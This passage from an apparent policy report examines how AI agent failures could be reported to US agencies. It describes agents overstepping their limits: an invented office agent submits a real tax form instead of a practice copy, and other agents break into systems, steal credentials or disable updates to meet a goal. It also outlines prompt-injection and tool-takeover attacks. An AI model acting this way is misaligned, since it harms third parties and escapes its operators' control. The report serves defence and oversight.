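The after-action report comes later, by which time the operator should have rebuilt its systems from verified copies, tested the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and recorded its decision to resume and the risk it accepted. A recipient can then judge whether the company removed the weakness or accepted some of it. For incidents during training, the agencies add a precaution they call "training-safe recovery", which means that the repair should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. A developer could otherwise train away the visible signs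 of a problem without fixing it, as the evidence about penalised reasoning suggests.

### When the fault is in the deployment

The Key Practices mainly address training and testing. An earlier guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, is more useful for agents at work in ordinary organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published it in May 2026 with CISA, the NSA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and divide the risks into five types.

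**Privilege.** In one of the guide's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. A report on such a case should list every permission the agent held, including those it never needed, so that other deployers can remove similar ones from their own agents.

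**Design and configuration.** If a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, an attacker who controls one component can use the outdated approval to reach accounts, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The useful details in a report on such an incident are when the system last checked a permission and what separated the agents from each other.

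An incident report needs to quote the agent's goal in its original wording, because a summary might leave out the ambiguity that caused the problem. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots, and it would have met its goal as written.

A small flaw could make several connected agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. Some might then produce false outputs that others accept as true. Investigators could not explain this failure from any single agent's transcript. They would need the messages between the agents and a map of which agent relied on which.

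**Accountability.** A report should record which account acted, who controlled it and who was responsible for the agent, so that someone can trace an action to the person or organisation responsible. In the purchasing scenario, the logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under the agent's trusted identity. Saul advises organisations to assign a human owner to every account that software uses.

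### Attackers and access records

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the October definition leaves out failures caused by attackers. The May guide's purchasing and customer support scenarios give his objection some support, because both involve an outside attacker. A deployer that collected only "control incidents" would probably discard incidents like these.

Existing rules arguably already treat these events as cybersecurity incidents. NIST also plans further guidance and, according to MeriTalk, is considering a Part A of its main incident-response guide for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Separating the two kinds of incident also helps analysis, because an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email needs a different fix from one that takes an unintended shortcut on its own.

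Companies often have to choose a category before they know the cause. Japan AISI observes that organisations often first identify an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover the AI's role only during analysis. Reporting the event with its cause marked "unknown" and classifying it later would be safer than waiting for the right label.

He also objects to the missing identity layer. The agencies do tell operators to limit agents' access and to revoke credentials that an agent has obtained. They also refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA reported that CISA has said the practices are aimed particularly at pre-deployment agents and other high-risk, non-public systems.

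This answers only part of the objection, because protecting a token doesn't record which agent used it or for what. A test agent can also steal real credentials, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. A company can fix the gap in its own reports by adding a field for the identity used.

### Which fields to include

Researchers and public bodies disagree about what else belongs in a report. The table's entries for the first three proposals come from the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

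| Proposal | Describing the system | Explaining the cause | Describing the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product and batch numbers, software versions | Open questions at first, a definite cause in the final report | Focuses on users |
| OECD | Context of use, degree of autonomy, interacting systems | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Covers many groups, including businesses and trade unions |
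| CSET | Technical documentation of the model, system and data | Detailed categories from the start | Adds how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can repair it |
| Ezell and colleagues | Exact version, settings, tools and access requirements | Redacted activity logs, with fuller logs for investigators on request | Not a focus |

The Commission's approach suits the first days after an incident, when little is known. Ezell and colleagues ask for more of the information another agent developer would need. Sidhu and colleagues try to meet both needs with staged reports. The first version contains what the reporter can reasonably supply, and later versions refer back to the same identification number. Each answer is labelled known, estimated or unknown. They also point out that simple fields can be ambiguous. For example, an "end date" might be the day someone fixed the system or the day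 the harm stopped.

Databases also need categories, or taxonomies, so that people can compare reports. Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy, which classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they happened. Others sort by harm, such as CSET's, which separates physical injury from financial loss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several taxonomies because people may reasonably classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

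A report needs a written account of events alongside its categories, because broad categories can hide differences in cause. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. A database could file both as collisions with similar injuries, although engineers would need to fix different problems.

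### A model report

In this invented case, an accounting firm asks its office agent to fill in a practice copy of a form, but the agent submits the real one. Details labeled "useful" would help another developer or deployer prevent a repeat, those labeled "identifying" could reveal who was involved, and those labeled "sensitive" could help a competitor or damage the product's reputation.

| Field | Entry | Mark |
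|---|---|---|
| Report status | Initial report; follow-up due in 30 days | Useful |
| Reporter | Larkmoor Accounting, with records from the agent's vendor | Identifying |
| Affected party | A state revenue department | Identifying |
| Timeline | 3 November: task began 14:02, practice page failed 14:04, agent submitted real form 14:09. Firm noticed on 5 November. All times known | Useful, identifying |
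| Detection | The department's confirmation email; no monitor raised an alert | Useful |
| Product and model | Clerkwell office agent, version 3.2, with model version and temperature | Useful, identifying, sensitive |
| Task | "Complete the practice copy of the employer registration form for an invented bakery" | Useful |
| Agent's actions | Met an error page, searched for the form's title, opened the department's website and submitted the form | Useful |
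| Instructed? | No. Reviewers found no hidden instructions in the pages the agent read | Useful |
| Limit broken | Implicit: a training exercise should not reach a real authority | Useful |
| Tools and permissions | Browser with unrestricted internet access | Useful |
| Identity used | The office manager's saved login | Useful, identifying |
| Tool calls | Eleven calls, none rejected; full list attached | Useful, sensitive |
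| Reasoning trace | "The practice page is unavailable. The official site has the same form." | Useful, sensitive |
| System factor | Agent's software required no confirmation before submitting a form (known) | Useful, sensitive |
| Contextual factor | Practice page was offline (known) | Useful |
| Cognitive error | Agent treated the two forms as interchangeable (suspected) | Useful |
| Reruns | Agent submitted the form in 3 of 40 runs on an isolated copy of the site | Useful, sensitive |
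| Impact | One false employer record, which the department deleted | Useful |
| Containment and fix | Firm suspended the agent and changed the password. Browser now opens approved sites only, and a person confirms each submission | Useful |
| Remaining risk | Agent could still submit the wrong form on an approved site | Useful, sensitive |
| Evidence kept | Transcript, browser log and a copy of the practice site | Useful |
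| Severity | 2 out of 5 on the vendor's own scale | Useful only with the scale |

Another developer could build a practice form, take the page offline and see where its own agent goes, without knowing who was involved. The revenue department would use the exact time and the login to find the false record and check for others.

The model version is harder to handle because it identifies the vendor, but agencies need it to compare reports. The timeline could use relative times, since most readers would learn as much from "five minutes after the page failed" as from the exact date and time. Even with relative times, a reader at the revenue department might recognise the invented bakery, so deleting the names would not make this report anonymous.

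The same case would have been a near-miss if the browser had blocked the department's website. The agent would have submitted nothing, and the main evidence would have been a rejected tool call. A report on that near-miss would be just as useful to other developers and much less embarrassing to file.

### Scoring severity

The "2 out of 5" is the least informative entry in the table because the agencies have not yet published a common severity scale. They list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work and ask companies to set their own scoring and criteria for now. They mention the actions an agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems as factors, but give no weights. The lack of a common scale matters because some of the practices may apply differently depending on an incident's severity.

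The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that severity also reflect the data and resources an agent could have reached. By that measure, the accounting firm's incident might deserve more than a 2, because the agent was logged in as the office manager and could perhaps have changed the firm's real tax records. A scale based only on the outcome would rate it near the bottom, since the damage was one false record that the department soon deleted. Until the agencies settle on a method, a report should give both the actual damage and the access the agent had, so recipients can work out their own score.

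## Channels run by CISA

CISA runs or helps run four channels that a company can use to share information about a failure: a partnership with industry, an online incident form, an automated feed of threat data, and a clearinghouse for software flaws. All four exist to help people defend against hackers, so they suit some agent failures much better than others.

Two invented events show the difference. In the first, which I'll call the email flaw, a hospital's security team discovers that a sentence hidden in an email makes a popular office agent forward private files to a stranger. Nobody has used the flaw in an attack yet. In the second, the accounting firm's case from the model report, the firm's agent is supposed to fill in a practice form but instead registers an imaginary bakery with a real state revenue department. The department's website works as designed, and the agent does not break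 into any system.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's standing partnership with technology companies, security firms and other agencies, including foreign ones. In January 2025 it published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to voluntary information sharing for organisations that develop, supply or adopt AI. According to CISA, the playbook covers how partners can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and which actions CISA may take afterwards. CISA doesn't commit to any particular action.

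About 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad shaped the playbook through two tabletop exercises. Microsoft and Scale AI hosted the exercises, in which participants talked through an invented crisis. One brought together 50 AI experts from 15 companies, along with several foreign cyber agencies, according to FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer*. CISA says in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it wanted to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". That could include some agent failures, although the playbook is about cybersecurity.

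The agent's vendor could describe the email flaw to JCDC, and CISA could then alert other companies whose agents read email. JCDC is also the channel most likely to accept a report of the false registration, because partners can explain an odd case to a person in plain prose. But a small accounting firm probably isn't a partner. If its vendor reported the case instead, CISA's staff would still have to decide whether an incident with no attacker and no damaged system fell within the agency's remit.

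### How the Traffic Light Protocol limits sharing

Under the playbook, the sender chooses a label that shows how widely recipients may share the information. The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which security teams around the world use. CISA and the other partners are supposed to follow the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely has to ask the sender first.

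| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use for the email flaw |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The exact hidden sentence, for the engineers repairing the agent |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Details of which customers are exposed |
| TLP:AMBER | As above, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A temporary setting that blocks the attack |
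| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A general description, so that other developers can test their agents |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice once the fix is available |

The vendor may therefore have to write several versions of the same report. If it sends only a RED version, CISA's staff will know about the flaw but can't warn anyone. If it marks the full report GREEN, hundreds of people may receive a working attack.

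TLP is a convention with no legal force of its own. It also controls only who receives information, so a GREEN report that names the hospital still identifies it to everyone in the community.

### The incident form

Anyone can report a cyber incident through CISA's website, according to CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024). Federal civilian agencies must follow their own reporting rules and deadlines, but CISA encourages other organisations to use the form voluntarily. When CISA moved the form to a new portal in August 2024, it said users could update their reports and share them with colleagues or clients. This helps security firms that report on a customer's behalf.

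In November 2026 CISA revised the questions on its cyber incident form to help its analysts spot when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, organisations now indicate whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form also uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. When several victims describe an intrusion in the same terms, CISA can compare their reports and warn other potential targets.

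This could work for agents that break into systems, because an agent with a stolen password leaves much the same traces as a person with one. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services. If all five organisations had noticed and filed consistent reports, CISA might have connected the events before OpenAI did.

CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. People can file without signing in, or by email. Those who sign in with a work address can save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA. They submit malicious files separately, using the incident's ID number to link them to the report.

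Half an hour is enough time to describe a stolen password, but not much time to retrieve an agent's transcript from a vendor and check it for private data. The check is needed because CISA asks that reports include personal information only when it is necessary to understand the incident. Many initial reports would therefore probably lack the transcript, which is the best evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

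The hospital has no incident to report until somebody exploits the email flaw. After an attack it could use the form, although "attempts to trick people" doesn't quite describe an email that tricked a program. The false registration matches none of the four categories. "Insider threat" is the closest, since the agent misused access it legitimately had, but that label would probably lead an analyst to look for a disloyal employee.

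### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) passes threat data between computers without waiting for a person to read it. The data consists of cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, and defensive measures, which are ways to stop one. For example, an indicator might be the address of a server that spreads malware, and the defensive measure might be a rule that blocks that address.

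Companies and public bodies can connect their systems to the service to send and receive data. CISA also offers a web form for submitting indicators and measures. According to a CISA notice in the Federal Register, the agency forwards what it receives to certain federal agencies automatically and in real time. FedScoop reports that CISA uses an AI tool to detect personal information in the data.

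AIS has had trouble keeping its contributors. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that participation had fallen, and that the number of indicators passing through the service had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed much of the drop in indicators to one federal agency that had stopped contributing, which suggests that the service had depended heavily on a few large suppliers. The inspector general also found that CISA had no outreach strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The number of indicators is a crude measure of the service's value, because a few current indicators may be more useful than many outdated ones.

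If an attacker exploited the email flaw, AIS could quickly share the address that received the stolen files. It would be less useful against the hidden sentence, which an attacker can reword as often as necessary. The false registration leaves nothing useful to block, because the only outside address in the agent's log belongs to the revenue department, and a firewall that blocked it would stop real businesses from registering.

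### Gold Eagle and VINCE

Advanced AI models now find so many software flaws that people struggle to sort and fix them. Two companies may scan the same program and send the same finding to a volunteer maintainer. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling agencies to create a clearinghouse for these flaws, and the government launched it in July as Gold Eagle. A senior official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said it should prevent duplicate work and confirm that flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government would then decide what to fix first. The White House did not name the participating companies.

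Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. People who leave contact details can join discussions with vendors and researchers.

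Software then analyses and ranks the reports for the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts may arrange a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor ordinarily keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. The clearinghouse is supposed to send confirmed findings and remedies to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. According to Steptoe, reported flaws and suggested remedies also appear publicly on VINCE.

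Sources differ on how Gold Eagle and VINCE fit together. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE, while ExecutiveGov reports that CISA calls it an additional reporting channel. Lawyers writing on Mondaq quote CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. The hospital, which has one flaw to report, should therefore use VINCE. Gold Eagle seems better suited to a developer whose model has found thousands of flaws.

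The email flaw fits this channel well. Under the federal definition in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, a security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. An agent that obeys a stranger's email and sends out private files has such a vulnerability. If other agents share the weakness, the analysts can contact several vendors at once, which the hospital would find hard to do alone.

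The hidden sentence may not work in every run, so confirming the flaw may take several attempts. The hospital should therefore say how many times it tried the attack and how many times the attack worked. The fix may also be incomplete, since a change to the model can make the attack succeed less often without stopping it.

The false registration is a poor fit because the agent defeated no security control. The firm could argue that the agent's software should have required a person to confirm each submission, and that this missing step was a flaw in a procedure. Analysts busy with flaws that hackers can exploit would have little reason to prioritise it. The Mondaq article adds that organisations should report active cybersecurity incidents through the existing incident channels, not through Gold Eagle.

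### How well Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising reports of flaws when the White House announced it, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A month later, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive found the clearinghouse's value still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said it could be valuable if it confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months.

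A delay that long would matter a great deal, because hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers exploited the flaws. A large collection of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack more than a thousand separate projects if one database held all their weaknesses.

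Other experts questioned whether the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing a great job, and that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, doubted that people would report to the clearinghouse first, but thought it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination. He also thought the government could help by telling operators which flaws to fix and how. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, so Lorenc has an interest in how the work is divided.

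The choice of who leads Gold Eagle is also contentious. It is based in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This makes some sense because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center and working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury has neither.

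Companies may also withhold information because they don't know what legal protection they would receive. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that this uncertainty could make them reluctant to report flaws that have no fix yet.

Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, since otherwise nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report on the White House's announcement in late November, describes the programme's purpose but does not give the number of flaws found or repaired.

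### Why the false registration has no destination

| Channel | Email flaw | False registration |
|---|---|---|
| JCDC | A partner can describe it, and CISA can alert makers of similar agents | A partner can describe it, but the playbook is about cybersecurity |
| Incident form | Fits once an attacker has exploited the flaw | No matching category |
| AIS | Can carry the attacker's addresses | Nothing to block |
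| VINCE and Gold Eagle | Fits well | Fits only if someone treats the missing confirmation step as a security flaw |

The accounting firm could still email CISA's general address, which accepts incident reports, but someone there would have to work out what the message was and who needed it. Even OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach, which described an actual intrusion, sat unread in a public mailbox at first.

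Reaching the right audience would be even harder. When a company reports a stolen password, CISA can warn other organisations that the same thief might target. Agent developers, firms that use similar agents, and agencies with public forms on their websites could all learn from the false registration, but none of CISA's four channels reaches all of them.

CISA could fix part of this with little effort. It helped write the definition of a control incident in October, so it could add "uninstructed action by an AI agent" to the categories on its form and forward those reports to CAISSI, which knows the models and their developers. The new category would attract some trivial reports, especially while the agencies leave "significant" undefined. But even a large number of minor cases would show analysts which mistakes agents make repeatedly.

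### The AI-ISAC that has not appeared

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a membership body through which companies exchange threat information, usually within one sector such as banking or energy. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC to cover a technology instead of a sector. The plan assigned the job of creating it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISSI (then called CAISI) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

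Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, later said that a draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among the agencies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that there was no timeline and that officials were still considering different options. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it had to create a parallel group. He was acting director of CISA by March 2026, so this update came before then.

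There is no sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. EdexLive's report on the White House announcement of November 2026 covers Gold Eagle, the White House AI task force and a CISA programme for infrastructure operators, but doesn't mention an AI-ISAC. This is weak evidence because a short news report can leave things out, though a new national centre for AI threats would have been an obvious thing to include.

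The plan described the centre's subject as "AI-security threat information and intelligence". Its members would probably exchange warnings about new phishing methods, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. They would want to know about the email flaw. The charter will determine whether they would discuss the false registration, and the officials drafting it could still include control incidents.

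### The November alert on agentic attack tools

CISA also issues warnings. On 30 November 2026, it warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. MeriTalk reports that CISA had seen and responded to numerous incidents involving such tools in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA named five frameworks, including ARTEX, which the FBI had warned about on 13 November. CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were affected.

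CISA turned what it had learned from individual victims into advice for everyone without exposing the victims, which is roughly how a sharing system should work for recipients. It told organisations to reduce the number of systems that attackers can reach from the internet, give accounts only the access they need, and store logs on a separate platform that intruders can't alter. It also recommended deciding in advance who may order the containment of an attack, which saves time when an attack moves quickly. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

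The alert covers malicious use, in which a person chooses the target and sets the agent to work, but not agents that exceed their instructions. CISA said that the frameworks had changed the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. This helps explain why CISA could produce the alert with its existing methods, since its analysts already had names for everything the tools did. They have no established terms for what an agent does when it can't open a practice form and goes looking for the real one.

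Some of the advice would still help, because limited access and protected logs restrain an agent whether or not a criminal controls it. But the accounting firm's agent submitted a valid form to a legitimate website, so the alert's advice on intrusions would probably not have led the firm to the fixes it made.

### Whether CISA has enough staff

All of these channels need staff to read reports, call companies and write warnings. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff after Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, the agency effectively closed a division that worked with businesses, foreign governments, and state and local authorities. Two ISACs that served state and local governments lost their funding. Organisations that used to ask CISA for help were turning to industry alliances and consultants.

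A government shutdown made this worse for a time in March 2026 by putting 60% of CISA's workforce on furlough. Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported that, according to Andersen, the agency could do little beyond responding to imminent threats.

The administration has since begun rebuilding CISA's staff. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By September, about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance. In late November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months.

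Even so, members of Congress heard on 19 November that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If that figure includes the 200 recruits, hiring another 400 would leave CISA nearly 600 short of its former size. New employees also can't immediately replace people companies had known for years.

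### CISA's place in federal AI policy

When Trump announced his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, he said it would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups. CISA already does much of this work with infrastructure operators, but it had no visible role in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could cause the task force problems in dealing with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

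CISA had been losing influence since the spring. A source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said Andersen joined early White House calls with technology companies about Mythos and similar models but had little effect on the process. An industry source told Axios CISA's employees no longer seemed able to work with companies or coordinate across agencies as they once had.

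CISA still has operational work to do on AI, but it seems to have little say over the policy. The June executive order gave it substantial work, including directives on how federal agencies fix software flaws. Andersen called the order "a fantastic success story" in MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. CISA also shares responsibility with the Treasury and the NSA for setting up classified tests of advanced models, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. It helps to run Gold Eagle, and it co-wrote the Key Practices less than two weeks after Trump announced the task force.

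This matters for incident reports because a company is more likely to report an awkward incident to someone it already knows. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. CISA already has a form for those reports and long-standing contacts in the sectors concerned. The task force could use both by working through CISA, although the cuts have left CISA with fewer staff to respond.

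CISA is also rebuilding the formal arrangements for these contacts. The administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a 2006 framework that let officials and infrastructure operators talk confidentially. Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that its replacement would deal explicitly with cybersecurity, allow working groups on particular topics, and include operators that had no clear place in the old framework. A working group on AI agents would give companies somewhere to discuss cases like the false registration, but Andersen did not mention one among his examples.

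On 8 October two House Democrats reintroduced a bill that would create an AI task force inside CISA, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force would coordinate the agency's work on AI security, advise organisations that deploy AI and identify gaps in the workforce. CISA would have a year after the bill became law to set up the task force.

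## Voluntary reporting to NIST, the NSA and the White House task force

None of CISA's channels suits the accounting firm whose agent registered an imaginary bakery, but federal guidance from October 2026 provides a way to report such cases. Three of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) concern reporting, one each to affected parties, the government and the public. Companies can voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about an agent that did something nobody asked for, even if no computer system was attacked.

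### Which report goes where

Some events call for both legally required and voluntary reports. According to National Law Review, a company should first make any reports the law requires, including reports of cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It can then send CAISSI and the NSA centre what it knows about the control incident or near-miss.

| Event | Required cyber report (CISA, law enforcement) | Voluntary report (CAISSI, NSA centre) |
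|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the email flaw to steal a hospital's files | Yes, if a law covers the hospital | Not a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent |
| An agent breaks into another company's server unasked | Yes, if a law covers the company | Yes |
| The accounting firm's agent files the false registration | Probably not | Yes, if the action counts as "significant" |
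| The browser blocks the agent before it submits the form | No | Yes, as a near-miss |

After a break-in by an agent, the company's voluntary report to CAISSI should differ from its cyber report to CISA. CISA mostly needs to know which machines and passwords the agent used. The voluntary report should explain the unsanctioned actions: what the operator asked for, what got in the agent's way, what it tried next and why no control stopped it. A copy of the cyber report would describe only an ordinary break-in.

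A company's lawyers will deal with the compulsory report first, which could delay the voluntary one. Sending a short notice to all the recipients on the same day would avoid that delay.

It is less clear whether the accounting firm should report. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. An office agent that fills in forms may not qualify as one. The firm's vendor is better placed to report anyway, because it has the transcript and can check whether the agent did the same thing for other customers.

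Developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organisations that were not its final target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package among the victims of 2026. He objects that the agencies did not write the guidance for the victims, since none of them was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He is right about the audience, but NIST, NSA and CISA also ask developers to set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents to the developers. The revenue department could use such a channel to report the bakery incident to the agent's vendor.

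The last practice asks companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

It is much less clear what happens to a voluntary report after it arrives. National Law Review's point-by-point account of the reporting practices describes no rules on how long CAISI or the NSA may keep a transcript, which other agencies may read it, or whether the sender will get a reply. Without rules on storage and sharing, a cautious company has a reason to leave information out of its reports.

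Without feedback, the company also gets little in return. If the vendor learned that four other developers had seen agents swap a practice form for the real one, it would know the problem was not unique to its software. A channel that only carries information to the government is closer to incident reporting than to information sharing, even if reporting is voluntary.

### The task force's demand for disclosure

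President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to submit recommendations, according to MeriTalk (2026). Counting from that date, they are due on 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who leads the Defense Department's technology work, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

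The task force first intervened publicly after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. It said AI companies have a national security obligation to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, adds that the task force would not tolerate late reports and expected companies to compensate those they had harmed and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

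UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* described the statement as a requirement, but noted that the task force had named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. The task force is a group of advisers and can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Clayton seemed to accept this on 17 October, when he cited the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. For now, a developer that doesn't report a control incident risks angering the White House but breaks no federal law unless an existing duty covers the event.

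At its first meeting, also in October, the task force agreed to develop a process for AI companies to give the government early warnings and systematic notifications. NDTV reported that the process would cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues", and that members did not discuss new laws or rules. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. The White House did not say what the standards would contain.

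The list of events needs work. Users of popular chatbots are always finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If developers had to report every jailbreak, officials would struggle to find the serious cases. The list also has no specific category for the false registration, which would have to count as an "other issue".

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more selective test. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", and would later have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. Developers would not have to report most routine jailbreaks, and probably not the false registration either, because registering an imaginary bakery poses little threat to national security. The same behaviour on a more sensitive website might pose a greater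 threat.

### What the White House Accord covers

The task force is building on an agreement that the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

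1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that repairs happen.

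The signatories also say that companies should promptly identify and resolve any issues. The passages The Western Journal quotes contain no promise to notify the government, victims or other developers. A company could therefore comply with those passages if it discovered that an agent had escaped, fixed the fault and informed its board, but never told the organisation that the agent broke into.

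The accord isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge that turning the steps into law may make sense later. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft has, however, agreed to let CAISI test its models before release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

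The accord also does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Clean audits at two companies could therefore mean different things. The terms of access will matter as much as the choice of auditor, as they did for METR and Redwood at OpenAI.

In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would let the government learn about problems that a company had not reported voluntarily. He pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws as part of the framework, but the accord gives officials no power to conduct inspections.

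Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table separates what had already happened from what officials and companies had only promised.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA centre | Published on 16 October |
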